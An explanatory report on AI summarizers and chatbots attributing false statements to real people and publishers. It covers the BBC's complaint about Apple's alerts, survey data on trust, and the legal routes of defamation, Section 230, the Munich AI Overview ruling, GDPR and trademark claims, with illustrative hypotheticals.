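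The sites' responses show how little control an organization has over the use of its name. Across the two accounts, EFF contacted five sites. WinBuzzer apologized, and the *Arabian Post* removed its article. The other three did not answer, and one of them, WebProNews, later falsely attributed another statement to McSherry that contradicted EFF's position.

EFF says that false quotations make the public and reputable media trust it less. This is plausible, especially when a quotation reverses EFF's position, but EFF gives no example of a journalist or supporter who stopped trusting it because of one. It does document the time its staff spent finding and disputing the quotations.

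### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries are the best-documented case of a summarizer's error reaching readers without passing through a writer or editor. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, shortened app alerts on newer iPhones. In December 2024, it produced a headline falsely saying that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was the suspect arrested after the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC complained to Apple, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

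Apple's software replaced the BBC's words but left its logo on the alert, so whatever the model wrote appeared to come from the BBC. *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that other false alerts under the logo announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship final before it took place, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. These errors affected both the publisher and the person in the headline.

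Apple did not respond to the BBC until January 2025, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to bring them back in italics, with a warning that the feature was still in testing and an option to turn it off for individual apps from the lock screen.

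This case is in the past, and the summaries' errors are weak evidence of how current models perform. Apple and the BBC have not said how many people saw each false alert, and no survey appears to have measured trust in the BBC before and after the alerts.

### Do readers blame the news brand?

The BBC later asked people about errors of this kind. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, which it produced with the research company Ipsos and published in October 2025, includes a survey of 2,000 people across the UK. Ponsford (2025) reported the first four results below in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, and the fifth comes from the EBU report on AI assistants.

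| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should make sure that AI answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if AI caused the error | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news (instinctive agreement) | 35% |
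| Would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of news contained errors | 42% |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its account of the research that people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible. But more people placed responsibility on AI companies than on news providers. Both the 23% and 35% figures concern the publisher's responsibility for a mistake made by AI, so the gap between them shows how much the results depend on the wording.

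With 2,000 respondents, the 42% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, which is a bigger problem. Someone who hears that a news summary "contained errors" may also assume that the publisher made them. A question stating that the publisher's article was correct might have produced a lower figure.

A publisher loses trust in this way only if readers notice the error and don't realize that the assistant caused it. Many won't notice, since just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. Readers who believe the false headline about Mangione have no reason to think less of the BBC until they learn it's false.

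Attribution errors may reduce trust in the assistant more than trust in the publisher. According to Eidosmedia, which sells publishing software, 76% of respondents said a sourcing or attribution error would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary. The figures were 84% for a factual error and 81% for opinion presented as fact. But these are also predictions, and they concern trust in the summary, so they can't be compared directly with the 42%.

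An experiment would give much stronger evidence. Researchers could show people the same false summary credited to a publisher, to a different publisher or to none, then tell some of them that it was wrong and measure how much each group trusted the publisher. They could also tell half of the people who learned of the error that the original article was correct, to see whether this restores trust.

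### Credit and traffic lost to a copy

A publisher can also lose out when an answer is accurate. If an assistant answers a question about the ferry and links to the *National Dispatch* reprint, anyone who clicks gives the *Dispatch* a visit, some advertising income and a chance to sell a subscription. The *Courier* paid for the reporting but gets none of these from that reader. It may have earned a fee for the reprint, but it loses the recognition that could bring readers back.

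In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro often cited copies of *Texas Tribune* articles. The test counted links, not visits, so it can't show how many readers the *Tribune* lost.

An invented calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that 10,000 people receive an answer based on the *Courier* story, that 30% of the answers link to the reprint instead, and that readers follow 1% of those links:

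$$10{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.01 = 30 \text{ visits}$$

The *Courier* loses 30 visits to the *Dispatch*, but 3,000 people receive an answer that credits the wrong newspaper. If half of the 10,000 people would have opened the *Courier* story without the AI answer, the *Courier* also loses most of those 5,000 visits, even if every link is correct. When few people click, citing a copy deprives the original publisher of more recognition than traffic, and most of the lost traffic comes from people reading the answer instead of the article.

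Real click rates may well be low. Digital Content Next (2025), a trade body for publishers, says AI assistants don't generate meaningful traffic to media websites. The EBU report also warns that answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews may be diverting people from publishers. Both organizations' members compete with assistants for readers, and both statements concern AI answers in general, not links to copies.

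A publisher may also disappear from the answers. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. IPPR treats the BBC's absence as a warning about the power of technology companies, but the BBC also blocks many AI crawlers. The finding doesn't show how often other sites received credit for the BBC's reporting.

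To measure the loss from copies, researchers would need to know which stories assistants used, which version each answer linked to, and how many people clicked. The two publishers can count the visits they receive, but only the assistant's provider knows how many people saw the answer and didn't click a link.

### Who notices, and what remains uncounted

The known cases came to light because someone who could recognize the error happened to read the text. Shambaugh read an article about himself, and Rudge knew what his colleagues had written. A reader without that knowledge would probably have accepted both texts. Two of the cases were also unusually newsworthy, since one involved a reporter who covered AI and the other a book about AI and truth. A false quotation in an obscure trade report could go unnoticed for years.

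Errors in private conversations are even harder to discover. Apart from Apple's alerts, all of these cases were discovered in published text that the injured party could read. If a chatbot wrongly tells one user that the regulator fined Brannock Freight, the company may lose a customer without learning why. This kind of harm could be common or very rare, and the published cases don't show which.

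The trade magazine Press Gazette maintains Tobitt's list of AI mistakes in journalism and asks readers to send in missing cases. The list is a useful collection of examples, but it doesn't show how often errors occur, because the number of entries will rise if people look harder, even if errors become less common.

Error rates from audits don't show how many people were harmed either. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of people who read news online get news from AI assistants, and 15% of those under 25. Multiplying these figures by the 31% of answers with a serious sourcing problem would not give the number of injured parties, because errors range from a missing link that may hurt nobody to a false confession that could lead to Owen Teale losing his job.

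A proper estimate would start with a random sample of real answers that name a person or organization. Researchers would check how many falsely attribute words or facts to that name, ask those affected what followed, and record whether anyone corrected the error. There is little public information on such consequences, apart from the losses that some companies claim in lawsuits. AI companies could supply part of it by publishing how many complaints they receive from non-users, how many they uphold, and how long a false statement keeps appearing after someone reports it.

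## When is a false attribution defamatory, and who is liable?

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or organisation. Many source attribution errors don't fit that description. If an answer credits the *National Dispatch* with the *Courier*'s ferry story, for example, the *Courier* loses recognition but nobody is accused of anything. Attaching a fine, a crime or a confession to the wrong name, however, may well be defamatory.

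In May 2026, a court in Munich held Google responsible for a false attribution in an AI Overview. Four prominent lawsuits in the United States and Canada have not led to a similar ruling. The AI company won one, the claimant withdrew another, and the courts had not decided liability in the other two as of their latest rulings.

### What a claimant must prove in the United States

Defamation is mainly a matter of state law, so the details vary. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court listed five elements:

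1. The statement is defamatory, which broadly means that it would lower the claimant's reputation.
2. The defendant published it to someone other than the claimant.
3. It refers to the claimant.
4. The person who received it would understand that it is defamatory.
5. It caused an injury.

The statement must also be false, and the defendant must be at fault. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person or company usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

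Publication and fault are hard to prove when software writes the statement. A summarizer may give each user a different answer, so people who find a false accusation by searching for their own name have not shown that anyone else saw it. Malice is a human state of mind. Adams notes that a claimant who sues an organisation must eventually prove malice in the people responsible for the publication, but nobody at Google reads an AI Overview before the user does.

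### Three errors under these rules

Suppose an AI Overview says that a regulator fined Brannock Freight for safety violations, when it actually fined Brannock Lines. The statement is false about Brannock Freight and would damage any transport firm's reputation. Google couldn't claim truth as a defense just because another company was fined. Brannock Freight is probably not a public figure, so it would need to prove negligence rather than actual malice. If the overview said only "Brannock", the company would also have to show that readers reasonably understood it to mean Brannock Freight.

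The leading case on invented or altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a magazine profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", among other things. The court recognised that a false quotation can harm the person quoted either by stating a damaging fact, as a made-up confession does, or by making people think less of them for supposedly having said it. But it also held that changing someone's words, even deliberately, does not amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. A jury found in Malcolm's favour in 1994.

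If a summarizer writes that the director Owen Teale admitted "the hull was unsafe in March" when the engineer Ruth Amsel said it, the quoted words are accurate but the attribution is false. The error turns an engineer's criticism into a director's confession, which is a material change. Amsel has no defamation claim.

By the same test, Scott Shambaugh would probably have a weak claim over the false quotations in Ars Technica, which were close to his real views. Lisa Feldman Barrett would have a stronger one over *The Future of Truth*, because a scientist's reputation can suffer if she seems to endorse ideas she considers wrong.

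The third error is a false claim credited to a reputable source, such as "According to the *Courier*, Brannock Lines falsified its inspection records." Under the common law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so adding "according to" doesn't protect the speaker. There are exceptions, notably for fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings, but they don't cover an account that gets the proceedings wrong.

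Naming a good source can still affect whether a writer is at fault. A writer who relies on a careful newspaper has usually taken reasonable care, even if the newspaper turns out to be wrong, but that argument fails if the newspaper never published the claim.

The *Courier* might also want to sue, since the answer attributes a false accusation to it. Its case would be harder because readers who believe the accusation have no reason to think badly of the paper. It would need to show that other readers took it for a careless or dishonest publisher.

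### Does Section 230 protect AI summaries?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed by a website generally can't sue a search engine for showing an extract from the page. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create, because the Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The dispute over AI summarizers is therefore about who created the summarizer's sentence.

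The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that the AI company composed the false statement. A blog version of the argument, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, reasons that the program writes new text and doesn't simply pass on someone else's. Perault reached the same conclusion in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, published in the same journal symposium as *Large Libel Models?*.

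AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes other people's information. Daily Journal rejects this argument when the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot published it. It also cites Volokh's point that human speakers rearrange familiar words and patterns too, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel.

*The Journal* (2025), published by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, takes a more cautious view. It accepts that defamation law applies to language models and that a model can contribute enough to original, unlawful speech to lose Section 230 protection. But it regards such cases as narrow and warns against liability rules that would work like censorship in advance.

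Even this narrow reading should leave most source attribution errors unprotected. No website reported that the regulator fined Brannock Freight or that Teale confessed, so the information could not have come from another provider. Immunity is much more plausible when a summarizer accurately repeats a false accusation from a page it links to, because the accusation came from someone else even though the summarizer chose the wording.

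Reason raises the stranger possibility that the chatbot itself might count as the separate content provider. The company could then claim immunity for the chatbot's words, and the claimant would have nobody to sue. Volokh objects that immunity for AI libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". His objection is strong in cases of conflation, because the websites behind the answer did nothing wrong.

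Volokh concedes that liability has drawbacks. Juries would have to judge complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible, and companies would face many more lawsuits, some of them baseless. These are reasons for legislators to consider changing the law, but they don't show that Section 230 already covers the companies.

US courts have said little about the question. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, a social media advertising case in which claims survived on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The judge assumed that the allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Starbuck*, Google sought dismissal on three other grounds, so Judge Adams didn't need to decide whether Section 230 applied.

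### The Munich judgment

LG München I decided case 26 O 869/26 under German law, which has no equivalent of the American malice rule. The claimants were the two Munich publishers, a publishing house and one of its companies, that an AI Overview had confused with dubious firms.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Searches for the publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced two false overviews |
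| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers demanded that Google stop. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form |
| 10 February | A new search produced an overview that was similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asked for more information |
| 23 April | The court held a hearing |
| 28 May | The court granted most of the injunction |

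Google's search box had suggested the word "scam" when someone typed the shop's name. One overview began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overviews then described subscription traps, frequent name changes and invoices based on phone calls that had never taken place, and advised readers what to do. Both cited a law firm's warning that was about another company and did not mention the publishers.

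German law distinguishes between someone who causes an infringement directly and someone who only contributes to it. Google argued that it was at most a contributor, because its search engine automatically displayed other people's information. It would then be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation, and it said the publishers' notices had not identified one.

The court held that Google was directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview answered the question with its own wording, headings and closing advice. More importantly, it connected the publishers with the dubious firms and accused them of constantly changing names, which none of the linked pages did. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result.

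Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had earlier limited the duties of search engines because they can't check the whole web and people couldn't use the web without them. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Google's AI overviews. Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on, without contacting anyone, and people could use the web through ordinary search results without overviews.

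Google also argued that users can follow the links and already know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside would correct it. The overview was complete in itself and carried no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

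The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because its article didn't mention them. The judges also worried that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, a victim whose case took some investigation might have no remedy against anyone. Volokh makes much the same argument against immunity in the United States.

Google defended some of the claims by pointing to customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not show the claims were true, and that Google had to produce evidence because the claims were so damaging. The ruling therefore covers more than conflation, since Google had made a claim its own by restating it, even where the claim may have come from a complaint on a review site.

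The court treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. It still banned the phrase because the opinion rested on a false connection to other firms. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

By the time of the judgment, the original text had disappeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google said an injunction was therefore no longer needed. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it and could not rule out that the old text would return.

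The publishers lost on two points. The overview said they worked with another firm, apparently a debt collector. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers' sworn statement had not denied it. The publishers also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview said this. A reader might have drawn that conclusion, but the court would not ban a reader's opinion. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google had to pay the other 80%.

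The order exposes Google to a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages, and the court did not need to find Google at fault. It is an interim injunction, which the publishers could win without a full trial by making their facts credible.

Google said in June that it would appeal (ASIS International, 2026). An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich, where interim cases end under German procedure. The Federal Court of Justice could review the Munich reasoning only if the parties also went through a full lawsuit.

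### What other German courts have decided

In September 2025, the regional court in Frankfurt considered a complaint from a group of doctors about an AI Overview on a surgical procedure. The doctors argued that Google was abusing its power in the search market. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* says the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable on competition grounds. The court refused an injunction because it did not consider the overview false when read as a whole.

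The two decisions are compatible. In the Frankfurt case, doctors complained of misleading medical information that might drive patients away, and the court considered whether a dominant company had unfairly obstructed other businesses. In the Munich case, publishers complained of accusations against themselves, and the court considered who had made the statement. A small company with a complaint like Brannock Freight's would find it easier to sue as the publishers did, because it wouldn't have to prove anything about Google's market power.

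Vetrugno sees a pattern across the German rulings. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and in May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair competition law. The results are similar, but they rest on different statutes and settle different questions. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give the first national ruling on who is liable for a chatbot's statements. A ruling on unfair competition would not necessarily settle what Google owes a company it has defamed.

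### Four lawsuits in North America

| Case | What the claimant says the AI wrote | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general sued the solar company over deceptive sales | A federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 |
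| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, faced accusations of sexual assault and had a criminal record | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler, was a convicted sex offender | MacIsaac ended it in July 2026 |

In *Walters*, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling from a gun rights group, but the real complaint had nothing to do with him.

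The case shows that the outcome can depend heavily on who receives the statement and in what setting. Google told the Delaware court that the Georgia judge had asked whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have been misled, and whether the journalist actually believed the statement. PPC Land reported that he did not. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert evidence about its warnings to users.

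Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could make things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. If knowing that language models sometimes hallucinate were enough to prove recklessness, every error by a language model would count as reckless, which would make the malice rule meaningless.

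Warnings can't be a complete defence either, or no AI answer could ever be defamatory. People act on rumours and anonymous tips, and Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models*, Reason's running collection of posts about these cases, that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error.

According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google nonetheless told a federal judge in Chicago in January that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers attached to them. That argument is hard to reconcile with the BBC's survey, in which many people said they completely trusted AI summaries, and with Google's case in Munich, where it emphasised how useful the overviews were.

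Google relied on *Walters* in *Starbuck*, without success. Starbuck complains of 22 answers from August to October 2025. Some falsely accused him of rape, invented an ex-wife or said he had pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg. He says the AI also invented its sources. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. In Delaware there was no evidence yet about which disclaimers users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the accusation.

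At this stage, the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, calls this standard unusually permissive. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the judge left the new legal questions about AI undecided.

Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. He says Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against him. Adams would not rule out that this was true, but it proves little without records from Google, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal conviction can also invent a user count. Two people approached Starbuck about things they had learned from Google's AI. His complaint doesn't name them, but his lawyer conceded at the hearing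 that they would probably have to be identified and questioned later.

Wolf River Electric has a more conventional case. The company alleges that an AI Overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it, and that none of the pages the overview cited contained that claim. According to its complaint, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had shown. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

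The size of those losses is less clear. The company told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Even the first figure would require about 165 cancelled contracts at $150,000 each, and a contract's price covers costs as well as profit. The federal judge did not assess the claim. He sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court, and no ruling on the merits seems to have followed.

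MacIsaac's case is the clearest example of conflation among the four. He said in interviews that the accusations came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname (The Canadian Press, 2026). He learned of the AI Overview when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly, according to the radio station 105.9 The Region, which carried the Canadian Press report.

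CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported in August that MacIsaac had dropped his claim, which originally sought $1.5 million. He filed the notice on 29 July, and neither side immediately explained why, according to The Canadian Press. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show whether he would have won. Canadian law would have suited him better than American law in one respect, because a claimant in Canada doesn't have to prove that the statement was false or that the defendant was at fault.

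MacIsaac also argued that Google should not have "lesser liability" just because software had published the words, as quoted in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. The Munich court accepted a similar argument, but no Canadian court will now rule on MacIsaac's argument in his case.

American courts may soon face errors less extreme than invented accusations. By Volokh's count, the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in the United States allege that an AI mischaracterised real material. In such cases the court has to decide how far a summary can differ from its source before it becomes false, which is close to the question in *Masson*.

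### The data protection route in Europe

People in the European Union and Norway can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb cited this rule when it filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer mixed this false story with true details, including the number and sex of his children and his home town.

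The complaint has an advantage over a defamation claim, because Holmen doesn't need to show that anyone else saw the answer or that it damaged his reputation. Noyb argues that a general warning about mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, and it asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. OpenAI could respond that its model does not store a sentence about Holmen that the company can look up and correct. That may be true, but it doesn't obviously excuse the company from controlling what the model produces.

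The GDPR protects only people, so a company such as Brannock Freight could not rely on it. The court confirmed that the Munich publishers could not rely on it either.

### What a provider must do after a complaint

In the United States, a complaint does not usually create a separate duty to correct an error, but it does change what the company knows. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because nobody there had reason to expect the false answer. A company that has received a detailed complaint can't easily argue the same when another user sees the same accusation. Adams notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract as possible evidence of malice.

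Liability is much less clear when the AI produces a different falsehood from the one the company was warned about. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 of the answers he is suing over. Adams had not seen the letters and assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have identified the same accusations. If the lawyers complained only about claims of sexual misconduct, Google could argue that it had no warning about the story of a shooting. Starbuck could reply that after so many inventions, Google should have expected any criminal allegation about him to be false. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one a court accepts could decide cases like his, because a model rarely repeats itself word for word.

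The Munich court was more specific, saying that Google should have compared the overview with its source pages. That check would have exposed the error quickly, since the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. The court considered whether liability should depend on a complaint but did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and online form. Removing the text was not enough to end the case, because Google would also have had to promise not to publish it again, with a penalty for breaking the promise.

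A provider could stop showing any summaries about a person after repeated errors. This would protect the person but also remove accurate information, and people with something to hide could abuse it. Blocking only the false sentence avoids these problems but may miss a paraphrase of it. Comparing each serious accusation with its source before showing it would be better than either, if the comparison is reliable.

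The details of a complaint also matter. The Munich publishers preserved copies of the overviews, recorded the search terms and supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms. They lost their challenge to the alleged cooperation because the statement didn't cover it. Someone in their position should identify each false sentence, the search that produced it and the page it cites, and provide evidence against every claim. An organisation normally has one month to respond to a GDPR request.

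### Users who republish the error

A user who copies a false answer into an article, a report or a post can be liable too. Under the repetition rule, a newspaper that printed the false confession attributed to Teale could not defend itself by saying that ChatGPT had supplied it. Teale would still have to prove fault, but could easily argue negligence if the summarizer had linked to the *Courier* story and the reporter never opened it.

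Many US states let a newspaper rely on a story from a reputable news agency unless it has reason to doubt the story. This defence would be hard to extend to a newspaper that relied on an AI system whose maker warns that it can be wrong. The warning that helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters could therefore weaken the defence of a reporter who ignored it.

Section 230 may protect people who share an answer online, because it covers users as well as services. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. Volokh argues that the AI company creates a chatbot's answer, which would expose the company to liability. If he is right, the answer is information from another provider, and a user who posts it unchanged might be immune. No court seems to have tested this, and the immunity would not cover someone who prints the answer on paper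 or rewrites it in their own words. It might not cover the person who wrote the prompt either, if a court decided that the prompt had helped to create the accusation.

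## Can a false attribution infringe a trademark?

A newspaper misquoted in an AI answer often has a weak defamation claim, but trademark law offers publishers another way to sue. It protects names that identify where a product comes from, so a publisher can object to its name appearing on text it didn't write, even if the text contains no accusations.

Several American publishers have sued AI companies on this basis. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss one of these claims, but that claim concerned articles a model had made up entirely, not pages it had misread. No US court appears to have decided either kind of claim on the evidence. In June 2026 a German court rejected a trademark claim over AI summaries.

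### Three claims under the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act of 1946 is the main US trademark law. Publishers rely on three of its provisions:

| Claim | Names it covers | What the publisher must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark infringement | Registered trademarks | The defendant used the name in commerce without consent, and consumers are likely to be confused about who made or sponsored the product |
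| False designation of origin | Registered and unregistered trademarks | The same |
| Dilution | Famous trademarks only | The defendant used the name in commerce after it became famous, in a way that is likely to blur or tarnish it |

Trademark dilution doesn't require confusion. *Journalistic Implications of AI*, a student law review article, explains that dilution can occur through blurring, which damages a name's distinctiveness, or tarnishment, which damages its credibility. Tarnishment fits false attributions better, since publishers fear that readers will trust them less after seeing errors under their names.

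Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the *Eastmoor Courier*'s story about the ferry, and the chatbot invents an article under the paper's name that calls the ferry "a floating coffin". The *Courier* could claim false designation of origin, and infringement too if it has registered its name. It would have to show that the chatbot's owner used the name in commerce and that readers were likely to think the *Courier* had written or approved the article. A dilution claim would fail because few people outside Eastmoor have heard of the paper.

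Brannock Lines, the ferry company, would have no trademark claim. The article uses the company's name to refer to the company, and nobody would think the company wrote the article. Trademark law can therefore help the publisher that an answer wrongly credits, but it rarely helps the people and companies the answer describes.

### How famous a publisher must be

A name counts as famous only if the general public across the United States widely recognizes it. Judge Stein applied this rule in *In re OpenAI* (December 2025) to Ziff Davis, which owns dozens of online publications. Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT sometimes misleadingly or inaccurately credited content to its publications, and it claimed that seven of its names were famous. The judge let the dilution claim proceed for *Mashable* and dismissed it for the other six, including *CNET* and *PCMag*.

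*Mashable* averaged 12.9 million visitors a month, within the six others' range of 3.2 million to 23.9 million, so size doesn't explain the difference. Stein distinguished *Mashable* mainly because the complaint described it as operating and winning recognition "under the MASHABLE Mark", but for the others showed only that the publications were well known. The complaint also gave no separate revenue for each publication and no details of how Ziff Davis had advertised the names, so better drafting might have saved some of the claims.

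Newspapers had less difficulty alleging fame in an earlier case against OpenAI and Microsoft, where Stein also let dilution claims proceed. Their complaint described long histories, national circulation and many awards. All these rulings concern what a publisher must allege, and the publishers would still have to prove fame later.

### The invented articles in the Cohere case

In February 2025, 14 publishers, including Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and the *Los Angeles Times*, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells a family of language models called Command. They alleged that when retrieval was on, Command infringed their copyright by fetching their articles and giving users copies or close summaries. They also alleged that when retrieval was off and a user asked for a particular article, Command often responded by "completely manufacturing the text of the requested article" and presenting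 it under the publisher's name. The claims for trademark infringement and false designation of origin concern only these invented articles.

Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. Judge McMahon refused on 13 November 2025 in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. She had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, and Cohere did not dispute that they owned the names.

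Cohere first argued that it had not used the names in commerce, because customers pay for access to its models, not for particular answers, and each answer goes to only one user. McMahon asked whether Cohere had shown the names to consumers "in connection with a commercial transaction". She found it plausible that it had, because users of Cohere's free online trial saw the names, and Cohere offers the trial to win paying customers. The invented articles could also draw readers and subscriptions away from the publishers.

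This may be the most vulnerable part of McMahon's reasoning, since a newspaper's name does little to advertise Cohere when it appears because a user typed it. She left the extent of the use for a later stage, when both sides would have gathered evidence.

Next, Cohere argued that the publishers had not identified anyone who was confused. Courts in New York usually assess confusion by weighing eight factors, such as how similar two names are and how sophisticated the buyers are. McMahon said she did not need to weigh them because Command used the publishers' exact names. She also accepted examples that the publishers' own investigators had obtained. She considered confusion especially plausible because the publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies, so a user could easily assume that Cohere had one too.

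Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use, the rule that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner's product, as when a shop advertises a genuine Chanel handbag. Cohere said it had used the publishers' names only to identify the articles users had requested, and that inventing the text did not change this. The publishers replied that the same logic would let any company put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed and described their complaint as "a classic passing-off claim", meaning a claim that a company sold its own product as someone else's.

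The judge was "doubtful" that nominative fair use applied but did not finally decide the question. Her order lets the publishers continue their case but does not find that Cohere infringed anything.

### When the summarizer misreads a real page

The order doesn't settle what happens when a summarizer fetches a real page and misreports it. With retrieval off, Command had no page to restate, so the articles came entirely from the model. If a summarizer reads the *Courier*'s story and wrongly adds that three passengers were hurt, most of the answer may still come from the *Courier*, and the link may lead to the real story. The attribution is then partly accurate, and a reader who follows the link can discover the mistake.

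Three lawsuits against Perplexity, whose product searches the web before it answers, come closer to this situation:

| Claimants | Trademark complaint | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* | Invented content under their names | The judge ordered Perplexity to hand over more user logs (April 2026) |
| Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Invented content, and omissions that Perplexity doesn't disclose | Perplexity asked the court to dismiss part of the copyright case (November 2025) |
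| The New York Times Company, Wirecutter and The Athletic | Invented content and misleading omissions | The publishers opposed a motion to dismiss their trademark claims (May 2026) |

The oldest of the three cases, *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. and NYP Holdings, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, includes claims for false designation of origin, dilution and copyright infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), Judge Failla held in August 2025 that Perplexity could be sued in New York and that the court there was a proper place to hear the trademark claims. She did not decide whether a false attribution infringes a trademark.

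Perplexity's logs could be more useful than that ruling. Moreno (2026), in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*, reported that the judge ordered the company to produce seven more months of internal records of user activity. Publishers' complaints rely on a few examples, often from their own tests. If the records include answers, they could show how often ordinary users saw false statements under a publisher's name.

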